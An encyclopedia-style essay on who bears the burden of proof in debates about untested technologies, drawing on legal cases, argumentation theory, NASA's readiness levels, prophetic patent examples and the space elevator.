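# Burden of proof in debates about whether an untested technology is feasible

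## What a burden of proof is and why untested technologies make it hard to assign

Someone who bears the burden of proof for a claim has to support it with reasons or evidence, and if they don't, nobody else has to accept it. The question of who bears it comes up in court and in discussions of technologies that nobody has yet built or tested. For example, an engineer says a certain device can be built, a critic says "prove it", and the engineer answers "prove it can't". Each has asked the other for proof, and if neither provides it, the conversation ends without either learning anything about the device. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of exchange "burden-tennis" in a 1988 review of a book by Jerry Fodor.

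People have disagreed about who bears the burden of proof in debates about flying machines, quantum computers and proposals to reverse ageing. Most of the vocabulary for sorting out these disagreements comes from law, because courts have to reach a decision even when the evidence is poor.

### Production, persuasion and the standard of proof

Lawyers use the phrase "burden of proof" for two obligations. The burden of production is the obligation to present enough evidence for a question to be worth considering. The burden of persuasion is the obligation to convince the decision-maker by the end of the dispute, and the side that bears it loses if the matter stays undecided.

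In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), a miner's disability benefits depended on the difference between the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. Andrew Ondecko had worked in coal mines for 31 years and claimed benefits for black lung disease. An administrative law judge in the Department of Labor found the evidence on both sides equally convincing and awarded him benefits under the Department's "true doubt" rule, which resolved ties in the claimant's favor. But a federal statute put the "burden of proof" on whoever asks for an order. The Department argued that the phrase meant only production, which would have left its rule intact. The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the history of the phrase and held that it meant persuasion when Congress passed the statute in 1946. A tie therefore had to go against the person asking for benefits,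 and Ondecko's award could not stand, even though there was no new evidence about his lungs.

If Ondecko had offered no medical evidence, he would have failed earlier, at the burden of production, before anyone weighed the evidence. That burden is low. Prakken and Sartor (2009), in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, report that some lawyers require only a "scintilla" of evidence, and others enough that reasonable people could disagree. They also note that when a party fails to meet the burden of persuasion, the judge or jury remains unconvinced that the claim is true, but need not be convinced that it is false. Rejecting Ondecko's claim therefore did not require finding that he was healthy.

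The two burdens can also fall on different people. In a murder trial, the prosecution doesn't have to anticipate every defence the accused might raise. An accused who pleads self-defence must bring some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that he did not act in self-defence. An engineer facing an open-ended list of things that could conceivably go wrong is in a position a bit like the prosecutor's.

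Debaters often say that the burden has "shifted", but Prakken and Sartor think that this usually confuses two burdens. The tactical burden falls on whoever would lose if no more evidence were presented, so it can pass back and forth during a trial, while the burden of persuasion stays where the law put it. Similarly, an engineer who produces an impressive calculation puts pressure on the critic to answer it, but does not transfer the burden of persuasion to the critic.

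Deciding who has the burden of proof doesn't settle the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. The philosopher Douglas Walton's *Burden of Proof* (1988) lists the three standards that lawyers recognise: preponderance of the evidence (more convincing than the evidence on the other side), clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Criminal courts use the strictest because they regard convicting an innocent person as a worse mistake than letting a guilty one go. The critic who says "prove it" hasn't stated a standard, and might be asking for a calculation or a working machine. Two people who agree about who has to prove the claim can still disagree widely about how strong the evidence must be.

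### Presumption

Ondecko also had to show that mining had caused his disease. This part of his case was easier because a regulation let the judge presume this for any miner who had the disease and had worked in the mines for at least ten years, unless someone rebutted the presumption. A presumption is a claim that people accept without proof until someone gives a reason against it.

The classic general account of the burden of proof comes from Richard Whately, an English churchman and later an archbishop, in his *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). He added presumption only in the third edition of 1830, according to a note in Godden and Walton's *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (2007). Whately insisted that a presumption in favour of a claim does not mean that the claim is probably true. When a court presumes a prisoner innocent, his accusers have to make their case, and he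 can wait for them to do so. The court is not estimating that most prisoners are innocent, and it can still hold him. Whately compared a debater who forgets that the other side must make its case to troops who could easily hold their fortress but march out and lose in the open field.

He then said that there is a presumption in favour of every existing institution, so the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes to alter it, "since a change is not a good in itself". People who say that the burden is always on the innovator are drawing on this passage, knowingly or not.

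Whately's reason for placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes a change applies only to actions. An engineer who wants public money, or wants a city to tear up its tram lines, is asking for a change and should justify it. An engineer who says only that a device is possible is asking people to change only an opinion. For opinions, Whately had a separate presumption against anything "paradoxical", by which he meant contrary to the prevailing view, because people can't be expected to give up what they believe until someone shows them a reason. He added that a paradox may be true, and that critics should condemn a false one for being false, not for being new. This presumption is hard to apply to an untested technology. Most people have never thought about the technology, so there may be no prevailing view.

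Whately also allowed one presumption to cancel another. Someone who proposes lifting a restriction is proposing a change, but can reply that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must show why it is necessary. Whately mostly relied on common sense to decide which presumption wins. Godden and Walton recount that in 1884 the logician Alfred Sidgwick objected that rules of this kind need an authority to lay them down, and that ordinary argument has none. Outside court, he thought, the only penalty for ignoring your burden is that your claim remains untested and an inquiring audience remains unconvinced. The engineer and the critic are in much the same position, because no judge presides over their debate.

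### Does the legal idea work outside court?

Walton defined burden of proof as an allocation, made within a reasoned dialogue, that sets how strong an argument one side needs to persuade the other. He took from law the degrees of persuasion, the use of presumptions to lighten or add to a burden, and the idea that the parties should ideally settle the burden at the outset. He added that the stakes can shift the burden. For example, if you pick up a gun and don't know whether it is loaded, you should treat it as loaded, even without evidence that it is.

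His account also explains what is wrong with arguing from ignorance, which he described as moving from not accepting a claim to accepting its opposite. This move is sometimes reasonable. In one of his examples, a customer says that a dry cleaner has lost her dress, but she has no receipt and the cleaner's books show no record of it. The judge reasonably rules for the cleaner, because the customer had the burden of showing that she had left the dress there. It would have been a fallacy for her to argue that she must have left it there because the cleaner could not prove she hadn't. The engineer commits the same fallacy if "Prove it can't" is meant as a reason to believe in the device.

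The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford objected in 2007 that this legal idea had been applied too hastily to ordinary argument. A court must make a practical decision, so it needs a threshold of proof and a rule for when the evidence falls short. Much ordinary argument doesn't end in a verdict. The participants want to become more or less confident of something, and it may not matter whether their confidence passes a particular threshold. If the engineer raises the critic's estimate of the device's chance of working from 5% to 20%, she has achieved something, and asking whether she has "met her burden" seems beside the point.

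Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, reply that trials and everyday arguments share a structure. They separate a global burden, which sets at the start who must prove what and to what standard, from local burdens, which come and go as people make particular claims and others question them. They borrow an example from the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in some property, and B is against it. M will invest only if he learns that it would be profitable. If he stays in doubt he won't invest, so A carries the risk of failing to persuade him, as a plaintiff would in court. B can win without saying anything, though silence is risky because B doesn't know how little it might take to persuade M.

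This is convincing about M. But M has to decide whether to invest, and Hahn and Oaksford's doubt was about arguments that don't end in a decision. Walton and Macagno also reply that unless a discussion is about some issue, nobody can say whether an argument is irrelevant or commits the fallacy of arguing from ignorance. This applies to arguments without a decision too, and it seems right, but it shows only that the parties need to agree on a question, not that they need to agree on how much evidence it takes to win.

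Walton (2014) still held, in *Burden of proof, presumption and argumentation*, that there is a lot to learn from the courts. This is true for an untested technology if someone has to make a decision, such as whether to fund the engineer. If two people only want to know how likely the device is to work, the burden of persuasion is much less useful, and Hahn and Oaksford's approach, which treats arguments as changes in probability, may serve them better.

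### What is different about a technology nobody has tested

A trial is mostly about something that has already happened. Ondecko's disease, if he had it, was there for doctors to find, whereas a device that nobody has built has left no traces. *Elements of Rhetoric* says that people establish past facts chiefly by signs, among which Whately counted testimony, and future events by examples and by reasoning from cause to effect. So the engineer and the critic both have to argue from known physics, from parts that already work, or from something similar in nature, and each can fairly complain that the other's evidence is indirect.

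The two demands in the opening exchange are also unequal, because the critic has to prove more than the engineer does. One working device would show that the engineer was right, but "it can't be done" covers every design, including those nobody has thought of yet. A failed prototype shows only that one design failed, so the critic can't prove the claim by accumulating failures. The critic needs an argument that rules out every design at once, which a law of nature sometimes provides.

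A court decides whether a party has met the burden of persuasion only after all the evidence is in. With an untested technology, the best evidence would come from building it and trying it, which might take twenty years and a great deal of money, and potential funders would like to see proof first. A critic who wants a working machine before anyone spends anything has set a condition that the engineer can't meet. Cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later, is an extreme case, because people have to sign up before anyone can know whether revival works. Walton thought that burdens of proof belong to this kind of situation, in which someone must act before they can know. He allowed people to act on plausible presumptions there, but said that objective evidence takes priority where it exists and that people should collect it when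 they can do so at reasonable cost. It therefore matters whether there is a cheaper test than building the whole machine.

The other difference is that people outside court can decline to decide. A judge faced with a tie still has to rule, and she does so by applying the burden of persuasion. A physicist who hears the engineer and the critic can reasonably remain undecided for years. But as Walton points out, in some choices doing nothing is itself a way of acting. A funding agency that suspends judgement for ten years has also not funded the device for ten years. An official there may have no opinion about whether the device would work and still have to approve or reject the grant.

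### Doubters and deniers

The word "sceptic" covers two kinds of critic, which the discussion so far has treated as one. A doubter says only that a claim about the technology has not been shown, while a denier makes a separate claim that the technology cannot or will not work.

Theorists of argument also distinguish doubting a claim from asserting a contrary one. *Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2001) calls a dispute "non-mixed" when only one party has put forward a standpoint, and only that party then has a burden of proof. When two parties have put forward contrary standpoints, the dispute is "mixed" and each has a burden of proof for its own. On this account, once an engineer has offered an argument that a device is feasible, it is up to the doubter to ask pertinent questions about it. But asking a question about a calculation is much less work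 than showing that no such device could exist.

Whately's idea of presumption is of limited help once someone denies that the technology is feasible. In *The allocation of the burden of proof in mixed disputes* (2010), Eveline Feteris finds it inadequate for everyday disputes in which both sides hold standpoints and neither has a presumption in its favour. Theorists have proposed competing rules for allocating the burden of proof in such disputes.

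In the opening exchange, the engineer's "Prove it can't" would have been a fair reply to someone who denied that the device could work, but the critic had said only "prove it", which expresses doubt. She might understandably have mistaken doubt for denial, because critics slide from one to the other, often within a single conversation. Someone begins by saying that nobody has shown the device would work, and a few minutes later says that of course it wouldn't. This is Walton's move from not accepting a claim to accepting its opposite, and a critic who makes it takes on a burden of proof, even if nobody notices.

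## Identify the claim: possible, proposed, forecast or already working

The engineer can shift between claims as easily as the critic can. Suppose her device is a hearing aid with no battery, powered entirely by the movement of the wearer's jaw. When she says it is "feasible", she could mean any of four things. She could be making a possibility claim, that the laws of nature allow such a hearing aid to be built. She could be making a proposal, describing a way to build it and saying that this way is worth examining or trying. She could be making a forecast, for example that shops will sell it by 2035. Or she could be making a claim of success, that she has built one and it works.

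A critic who answers "no, it isn't" could be denying any of these claims, and a failed test can refute one while barely affecting another.

| Claim | What the engineer asserts | What its denial asserts | Evidence that bears on it | What a failed test would refute | What it would not refute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility claim | Some hearing aid could run on jaw movement alone. | No hearing aid of any design could. | How much power a moving jaw can supply, and how little a hearing aid can run on | At most, the design that failed | The claim itself, because another design might work |
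| Proposal | A strip that bends in the ear canal might supply the power, and it is worth building one to find out. | It isn't worth building one. | Calculations, bench tests of the strip, the cost of a trial | The hope that this version of the strip would supply enough power | The judgement that it was worth trying |
| Forecast | Shops will sell the hearing aid by 2035. | Shops won't sell it by 2035. | Results so far, funding, how long similar products took | Nothing outright before 2035, though it makes the forecast less likely | The possibility claim, even if 2035 passes and no shop sells one |
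| Claim of success | She built one, and it ran for a week on a wearer's jaw movements. | She didn't build it, it didn't run, or something else powered it. | Her records, an inspection of the device, other people's attempts to repeat the result | The claim that it works as she described, if the testers used her device in good order or a faithful copy | The possibility claim |

People can reject a proposal without disputing any fact about the technology. Two funders might agree that it has a 5% chance of working, but one pays for a trial while the other prefers to spend the money elsewhere.

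The claims also differ in strength. If the hearing aid already works, or if shops will one day sell it, it must be possible, but it could be possible without anyone ever making it. The probability that shops will sell it by 2035 is the probability that it is possible multiplied by the probability that, if possible, it reaches the shops by then. If the engineer puts these at 90% and 10%, her forecast should be 9%. Proving beyond doubt that the device is possible would raise the forecast only to 10%.

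### One working example, or an argument about every design

Logicians call a possibility claim existential because it is true if at least one thing of a certain kind exists, in this case a design that would work. Its denial is universal because it covers every possible design. One working hearing aid that runs on jaw movement would therefore prove that such a device is possible, even if it were ugly and cost a million dollars, but no number of failed ones would prove it impossible.

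The critic might try to rule out every design by arguing that a moving jaw could never deliver more than 10 microwatts to a device in the ear, and that no hearing aid could run on less than 100. Both limits have to hold for all possible designs. If 100 microwatts is just what today's hearing aids need, the critic has shown only that they wouldn't run on jaw power.

One example is enough to support an engineer's claim only if the claim is modest. American patent law has a similar limit. An applicant must "enable" an invention, which means describing it well enough for a skilled person to make and use it without undue experimentation. According to *The Enablement Requirement*, a chapter of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners, a single working example prevents an examiner from objecting that nothing is enabled, but the examiner may still object that the applicant has enabled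 only part of what the patent would cover.

The manual's main illustration is *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023). Amgen had claimed a whole class of antibodies, defined by their ability to bind to a particular protein and block it. The class contained millions of antibodies, of which Amgen had identified 26 by their structure. The Supreme Court held the claims invalid, remarking that "the more one claims, the more one must enable". The 26 examples showed that some antibodies could bind to the protein and block it, but they did not show a skilled person how to make and use the whole class.

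The engineer can make the same jump without noticing. Her working hearing aid proves that jaw movement can power a hearing aid. If she says it will work for anyone with hearing loss, she is making a universal claim, which can be refuted by one wearer whose jaw is too stiff to power the device.

### NASA's readiness scale

Organisations that buy untested technology need a consistent way to make these distinctions. Many use technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that began at NASA. Héder (2017), in *From NASA to EU*, traces the idea to 1969, when NASA was planning space stations to follow the Apollo programme. Aviators already reviewed whether a plane was ready to fly, and the new idea was to review whether the technology was ready for development of the station to start. Three NASA officials published a seven-level version in 1989, and their colleague John Mankins added the top two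 levels. They created the scale because new missions too often failed to use technology that NASA's own researchers had developed. When NASA managers compared successes and failures, they found that the successful projects had brought their technology closer to flight readiness before handing it over.

NASA's current engineering rules, *NPR 7123.1D*, set out the evidence required for each level. Level 1 requires peer-reviewed research on the principles behind the idea. At level 2, someone has thought of a practical application, but there is no experimental proof or detailed analysis to support it, and NASA describes this stage as "speculative". Level 3, proof of concept, requires documented analysis or experiments that confirm engineers' predictions about the most important quantities. Level 6 requires a high-fidelity prototype of the system, or of a major part of it, that has been shown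 to perform as predicted in a relevant environment, one that reproduces the conditions most likely to make the new technology fail. Level 9 requires documented results from a real mission.

For the hearing aid, level 1 might be published measurements of how the ear canal changes shape when people chew. The engineer would reach level 3 when a strip on her bench produced about as much power as she had calculated, and level 6 when a complete prototype worked in warm, damp, waxy ears. She would reach level 9 only when people wore the finished product in daily life.

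Beauchamp and Frerking (2023), in *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide*, trace one technology from level 1 to level 9 of NASA's readiness scale. Terrain relative navigation lets a spacecraft locate itself during landing by matching its own pictures of the ground with earlier pictures from orbit. It reached level 1 in 1989, in a study of how to land at a precise spot on Mars, and level 2 only in 2004. It reached level 3 a year later, when researchers showed by analysis and experiment that they could match the two kinds of picture. They flew a prototype on a helicopter in 2015 (level 6), and in 2021 the system guided a rover down to Mars (level 9). In 2005, a critic who said that nobody had ever landed a spacecraft this way and an engineer who said that the method had passed its first tests would both have been right.

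The scale doesn't match the four kinds of claim exactly. Level 2 is clearly a proposal and level 9 a claim of success, but the levels between them are also claims of success, about smaller things. At level 3 the engineer can say that her strip works on a bench, which is a real result about the strip. Whether "it works" is true therefore depends on what "it" is and where it has to work. Beauchamp and Frerking give the example of a technology qualified for Earth orbit but not for the surface of Mars.

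A technology readiness level is not a forecast. Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015), in *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, interviewed people at seven organisations that use the scale, including NASA, BP and Google, and listed 15 problems with it. Two of the problems are that a level doesn't indicate how much effort the next one will take or how likely the technology is to reach it. A BP manager described a blowout preventer (the device that seals an oil well in an emergency) that was at level 3 because nobody had tested its valves under the sea. He said that a test in a pressure chamber would quickly bring the valves up to level 5. Terrain relative navigation, by contrast, took eight years to go from level 3 to level 5.

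Still, the levels do seem to help predict how development will go. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 US defence programmes. Those whose technologies had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished practically on time and on budget, while the others ran 20 months late on average, with development costs 32% higher. This is only a correlation, and programmes with mature technologies may have been easier in other ways. The study also covers large weapons programmes that already had a buyer, so it is weak evidence about a hearing aid at level 3.

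Another complaint is that the levels are subjective. A manager at John Deere, the tractor maker, told Olechowski and colleagues that people who favour a technology inevitably rate it higher than others do. Beauchamp and Frerking report that at NASA, technologists overestimated readiness while managers of flight projects were too averse to risk. They add that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised NASA's assessments as subjective. In response, NASA wrote a guide with clearer definitions and a list of questions for each level, which assessors must answer with objective evidence.

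Clearer wording may not be enough, because words like "demonstrated" and "proven" don't specify how strong the evidence must be. A risk manager at the aircraft maker Bombardier described reviews in which one person asks for a particular test and another says a simulation will do, even though both have read the same definition.

The scale also rates parts one at a time, although parts that work separately can fail together. In *Technology readiness levels*, Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues (2020) surveyed users about the 15 problems with the scale. The users rated those involving the complexity of whole systems as the most critical.

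Héder argues that the scale lost much of its precision when other organisations borrowed it. In the 1989 version, the level a component needed before it could fly depended on the type of component. NASA could accept electronic circuits at level 5, after ground tests, but wanted propulsion systems to reach at least level 6 and preferably level 7. The European Union later adopted the scale for its research funding in every field, from nanotechnology to computing, mostly without adapting it to each one. Héder predicted that applicants would abuse it to win grants. Hardly any of the EU projects had ended when he wrote, so this was not a finding, but it fits what the manager at John Deere said about people who favour a technology.

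### Predicted and actual results in patents

The patent system makes a simpler distinction, between results an inventor expects and results an inventor has obtained. An American inventor doesn't have to build an invention before patenting it. When Gordon Gould applied for a patent on a light amplifier, now better known as a laser, nobody had built one. A federal court held in 1987 that an application that explains how to do something can't be rejected merely because nobody has done it before.

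Applicants usually support their descriptions with examples, and USPTO's *Properly Presenting Prophetic and Working Examples in a Patent Application* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A working example reports work someone did and the results. A prophetic example describes an experiment nobody has performed and the results the inventor expects. The applicant doesn't have to guarantee that a prophetic example works, but must not write it in the past tense, and knowingly reporting an experiment that never took place is fraud. So the engineer may write "the strip powers the hearing aid for a day" before she has tried it, but "the strip powered the hearing aid for a day" only afterwards.

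Under the patent rule, only the verb tense distinguishes a predicted result from an actual one, and most readers have never heard of the rule. Freilich and Ouellette (2019), in *Science Fiction*, quote a patent in which a 46-year-old woman with shoulder pain receives an injection of botulinum toxin, and her pain substantially eases within one to seven days. The example reads like a case report, but the present tense suggests that there was no such patient. Freilich (2019), in *Prophetic Patents*, read 1,000 of these predicted, or "prophetic", examples and found that 41% gave detailed results, usually with numbers.

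She also sorted more than 12 million examples from US chemistry and biology patents and applications by verb tense, and estimated that about 17% of those in granted patents were prophetic. About 6% of the patents with examples had only prophetic ones. To see whether scientists noticed, she checked how a scientific publication had cited each of 100 patents with only prophetic examples. In 99 cases, the publication gave no sign that the information was a prediction.

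Freilich's count probably overstates how many scientists were fooled, because it treated a citation as mistaken if it didn't make clear that the example was prophetic, and an author could know this and not mention it. But readers would be misled either way. The one publication that cited its example correctly said that the idea of microneedles, tiny needles for delivering drugs through the skin, dated from the 1970s and that nobody demonstrated it experimentally until the 1990s. Its author was named as an inventor on 34 patents and applications, so he presumably knew the convention.

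Honest applicants would lose very little by clearly labelling untested predictions. Freilich and Ouellette interviewed 26 professionals who draft patents, and those who used prophetic examples agreed that they could get an equally strong patent if they labelled them that way. Several suggested that the examples could help impress investors, who might not be able to tell them from real experiments. In its 2021 notice, the Patent Office recommends labels as best practice but doesn't require them.

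### What goes wrong when people mix up the claims

A common error is to attack a proposal as though it were a claim of success. Freilich gives the example of Hwang Woo-suk, whose team reported in 2005 that it had cloned human embryos. The data were fake, the journal retracted the paper, and almost ten years later Hwang received a US patent on the technique. The stem cell scientist Jeanne Loring's first reaction was "You can't patent something that doesn't exist." She had good reason to distrust Hwang, who had falsely claimed success. But she was wrong about patents in general, as Gould's laser shows, because a patent doesn't certify that anyone has made the invention work.

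Similarly, a critic who tells the engineer that nobody has ever worn her hearing aid is right, but the engineer hasn't claimed that anybody has. To criticise her proposal, the critic could argue that the strip would crack after a week, that she has overestimated how far the ear canal moves, or that the trial would cost more than the answer is worth. But proponents often encourage this confusion. If the engineer's brochure says that the hearing aid "runs all day on three meals", readers will think it already works, and the critic can fairly ask for the data.

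Treating a proposal as a success can also do harm. An inventor usually can't patent what someone else has already disclosed, and Freilich points out that a prophetic example can count as a disclosure even if it is incorrect. The first person to make the invention work may then struggle to get a patent because someone else predicted it on paper.

Proponents make a different error when they retreat from a forecast to a bare possibility. Suppose the engineer tells investors that shops will sell her hearing aid by 2035. The critic replies that she has no prototype, that her strips keep cracking and that hearing aids take years to get through approval. She answers that no law of physics rules it out. This may be true, but it doesn't answer the critic, whose objections were all about the date. Using the earlier figures, the critic could concede that the device is certainly possible and still give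 the forecast only a 10% chance. Philosophers call this move a motte-and-bailey, after a medieval castle whose defenders lived in a courtyard and withdrew to a tower when attacked. The forecast is the courtyard and the bare possibility is the tower, so the engineer defends the possibility to the critic and returns to the forecast with investors once the critic has left.

People should weaken their claims when they meet a good objection. An engineer who says "you're right, I can't defend 2035, but I still think it's possible" is arguing honestly. She misleads her audience if she defends only the weaker claim and lets them go on relying on the stronger one. A critic can find out which she is doing by asking whether she withdraws the date. If she does, the investors should hear about it too, since they may have invested because of that date.

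Critics also retreat to weaker claims when challenged. Suppose a critic says that a jaw-powered hearing aid will never work, and when the engineer asks for the argument, the critic answers that nobody has shown that it does work. That doubt may be perfectly reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than the original denial. The engineer can fairly ask whether the critic still means "never". If so, the critic still needs to give an argument that covers every design.

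## Decide which side must argue for what

Once people have stated their claims, they still have to agree on who must argue for them. Philosophers and theorists of argument have proposed several seemingly conflicting rules for this.

One example is the space elevator, a proposed cable from the equator to a counterweight beyond geostationary orbit, which is about 36,000 kilometres up. The Earth's rotation would keep the cable taut, and cargo could climb it without a rocket. The cable is the hardest part because it must be extraordinarily strong for its weight or it will snap under its own load. Nobody can yet make such a cable anywhere near the required length. An engineer might say that a space elevator is possible. A doubter could reply that she hasn't shown this, and a denier could reply that nobody could ever build one.

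### Whoever asserts must prove

The most familiar rule is that whoever asserts something must prove it. A speaker who asserts a claim invites others to rely on it, and she can avoid the burden by claiming less. Without a rule like this, people could make claims much faster than anyone could check them.

But in many disputes both sides assert something. Bodlović (2020), in *Presumptions, burdens of proof, and explanations*, points out that the rule, read literally, then gives both sides a burden, although people often quote it as if it burdened only one. He says they might mean that the burden falls on whoever spoke first, whoever said something controversial, or whoever made the positive claim.

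If the burden of proof falls on whoever makes the first claim, accident often decides who bears it. A skeptic who opens the conversation by calling space elevators impossible bears the whole burden, but the engineer would have borne it if she had first claimed they were feasible.

You can prove some negative claims, such as that there is no milk in the fridge, by looking. This undermines the usual reason for putting the burden on the positive claim, which is that you can't prove a negative. It can also be hard to say which claim is the negative one, since "a space elevator is impossible" means the same as "every possible cable would snap". The distinction is better used to decide who argues first. Under van Eemeren and Houtlosser's "priority principle", which Bodlović mentions, both sides have to defend their claims, but if the negative claim is harder to prove, the side with the positive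 claim goes first. This suits the space elevator, because the denier can more easily say which physical limits matter once the engineer has described a design.

### Whoever departs from accepted opinion must prove

A separate rule puts the burden on whoever says something controversial, and Whately's presumption against paradox was a version of it. The best defence of this rule is that nobody has time to re-examine everything. In Bodlović's example, the evidence that the Earth is round is so overwhelming and well known that someone who says it is round needn't supply any, while someone who disagrees has to give a reason.

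One objection is that accepted opinion can be wrong. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, recount how doctors in the early 1980s believed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting evidence that linked ulcers to a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. Marshall submitted a study to the annual meeting of the Australian Gastroenterology Society, but it was one of only eight rejected out of 67 submissions. By 1988 the pair's double-blind trial of antibiotics against the standard treatment had clearly shown the bacterium's role. The US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think doctors had put too heavy a burden of proof on the new theory.

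They also explain why defenders of an established theory seem to have less to prove. Both sides have the same burden, but the defenders have usually met theirs already, with evidence collected years ago. On this view, a consensus is only shorthand for the evidence behind it, and is not itself evidence. That seems right for specialists who can examine the evidence themselves, but for an outsider who can't, agreement among most specialists is surely some reason to believe them.

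Accepted opinion also varies with the audience, and people argue about what it is. *Burden Of Proof: A Negociable Argumentative "Chore"* (1998) examines French television debates about astrology, telepathy and similar subjects, in which each side tried to present its view as the accepted one. Supporters called telepathy a well-attested fact. One rationalist guest said he had nothing to prove, and a medium answered that it was "exactly the reverse", because mediums are not scientists and can't be expected to explain their powers. The paper also quotes the physicists Targ and Puthoff, who wrote in 1977 that in an age of gravitational waves and "quantum interconnections" the burden fell on sceptics who ruled out paranormal abilities altogether.

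### Every challenged claim needs support

Some philosophers would do away with privileged claims altogether. *Shifting the Burden of Proof?* (Rescorla, 2009) contrasts "dialectical egalitarians", who hold that anyone who asserts a claim must defend it when challenged, with "dialectical foundationalists", who exempt some claims. Rescorla broadly agrees with the egalitarians. Their rule is attractive because it prevents anyone from winning an argument by declaring their own view too obvious to defend.

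One objection is that a critic could then keep asking "why?" forever. In *Epistemic and dialectical regress*, Rescorla replies that this regress is harmless. He holds that any claim can be challenged in discussion, but he allows that some beliefs can be justified without resting on further beliefs. Someone can therefore be justified in believing something even if she eventually runs out of arguments to give a persistent questioner.

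Another objection is that some challenges are silly. Rescorla imagines introducing himself at a cocktail party to a stranger who demands that he justify his claim to be called Michael. He says he would decline to argue, and that this would break no rule of argument, just as declining a game of chess breaks no rule of chess. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, think we could equally say that he has no significant burden in that setting.

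For the space elevator, it doesn't much matter which description is better. The engineer can stop arguing with a tiresome critic, but she can't then claim to have won.

### The burden follows the cost of error

Dare and Kingsbury argue that uneven burdens of proof are much rarer than people suppose. When the aim is to find out what is true, they say, the burden is normally "on all of us alike". It becomes uneven mainly when people care more about something other than the truth. In a formal debate, for example, a bad argument stands until the other team rebuts it, because the judges are assessing the debaters, not the motion. Similarly, a New Zealand court dismissed a cannabis possession charge because the police search had been unreasonable, even though police had found the cannabis in the man's pocket.

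People may also care more about safety than about truth. A handyman comes to clear Tim's gutters and finds that his ladder is too short, so Tim offers his own. If the handyman asks whether it is safe, Tim has to show that it is. Dare and Kingsbury attribute this burden to the harm a mistake could do, rather than to Tim being the one who asserts that the ladder is safe: "better a hundred gutters go uncleaned than one gutter-cleaner falls".

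They also allow exceptions when an uneven burden helps people find the truth. Tax authorities make taxpayers prove their income because taxpayers have the records. Similarly, an engineer who has done unpublished calculations can produce them more quickly than a critic can reconstruct them.

The ulcer story shows that how much evidence people need depends on what they are deciding. Dare and Kingsbury quote a critic of the usual version of the story, who pointed out that acid-reducing drugs already healed about 95% of cases within several weeks with few side effects, while the proposed antibiotics had unpleasant side effects. A doctor could therefore have found the evidence good enough to believe that a bacterium caused ulcers, but still have wanted more before changing what she prescribed.

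Aijaz and colleagues reply that "burden of proof" covers two obligations here: an attitudinal burden to have enough evidence for what you believe or do, and a dialectical burden to present evidence in a discussion. You can have either burden without the other. For example, you need good grounds for believing that the Earth is slightly flattened at the poles, but you needn't present them every time you mention it.

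They agree with Dare and Kingsbury about having evidence. If people care only about the truth, neither a claim nor its denial can need stronger evidence than the other, because anything that makes one more probable makes the other less probable by the same amount. The burden becomes uneven only when one mistake would do more harm than the other. Suppose you are late for an appointment and reach an unexpected fork in the road. A wrong turn either way would be equally bad, so you should go where the evidence points. But wrongly trusting the ladder could kill the handyman, while wrongly distrusting it would leave a gutter with some leaves in it.

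The obligation to present evidence is uneven much more often, even when everyone cares only about the truth, because people have limited time. Someone who claims to have achieved cold fusion should explain why the claim deserves to be taken seriously before others look for the mistake. Aijaz and colleagues treat this as a rule of thumb with exceptions. For instance, if an outrageous rumour is spreading, it may be best to rebut it at once, because people are quick to believe sensational stories.

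This reply explains a good deal of the disagreement. People who say the burden is on the innovator are often right that the innovator should speak next, but it doesn't follow that the innovator needs better evidence than the critic.

### Recommending an action and only proposing it

The engineer may also want people to do something, such as pay for the elevator. In some influential work on how groups decide what to do, Walton and several computer scientists held that merely proposing an option carries no burden of proof. On this view, a person who can't defend a proposal needn't withdraw it, since it may turn out to be the only option left.

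Godden and Wells (2022), in *Burdens of Proposing*, disagree. They distinguish someone who recommends an action, meaning that she puts it forward as the one to take, from someone who only proposes it as an option to consider. Both have a burden of proof, but the proposer's is lighter. They state the difference with two symbols from modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. If Φ is the action, then:

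- a recommender must show □Φ, that "We should / ought to / must Φ";
- a proposer must show ◇Φ, that "We may / can Φ".

The proposer has to show this only if somebody asks, and the question can be about any of four kinds of possibility.

| Kind of possibility | What the proposer has to show | A matching objection to building a space elevator |
|---|---|---|
| Worldly (◇W) | The action is metaphysically, physically and technologically possible. | No material could hold the cable up. |
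| Deontic (◇D) | The action is permissible. | International law wouldn't allow it. |
| Instrumental (◇I) | The action would achieve the shared goal or solve the problem. | It wouldn't make reaching orbit any cheaper. |
| Practical (◇P) | The group has the time and other resources. | Nobody has that much money. |

A recommender has to answer all of these objections too, because it makes no sense to say that we ought to do something we can't do. She also has to answer the objection that some other option is better, which a proposer can ignore. If the engineer says "we should build a space elevator", a critic can fairly reply that reusable rockets would do the same job for less. If she says only "we could build a space elevator", that reply doesn't refute her, even if it's true.

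Godden and Wells draw these standards from an invented group of conference-goers looking for dinner in East Lansing, Michigan. One man suggests the Hard Rock Cafe, and the others take it as a joke because the nearest one is in Chicago. David suggests the Faculty Club, although the group believes that none of them is a member and that it doesn't admit students. Matt then reveals that he is a member and can sign students in. This makes the proposal workable, but Godden and Wells still blame David because, as far as he knew, it wasn't. They approve of Jean, who says that they could go to an Italian restaurant if it weren't so far away. Someone has brought a minivan, but her suggestion would have been responsible without it because she admitted the problem.

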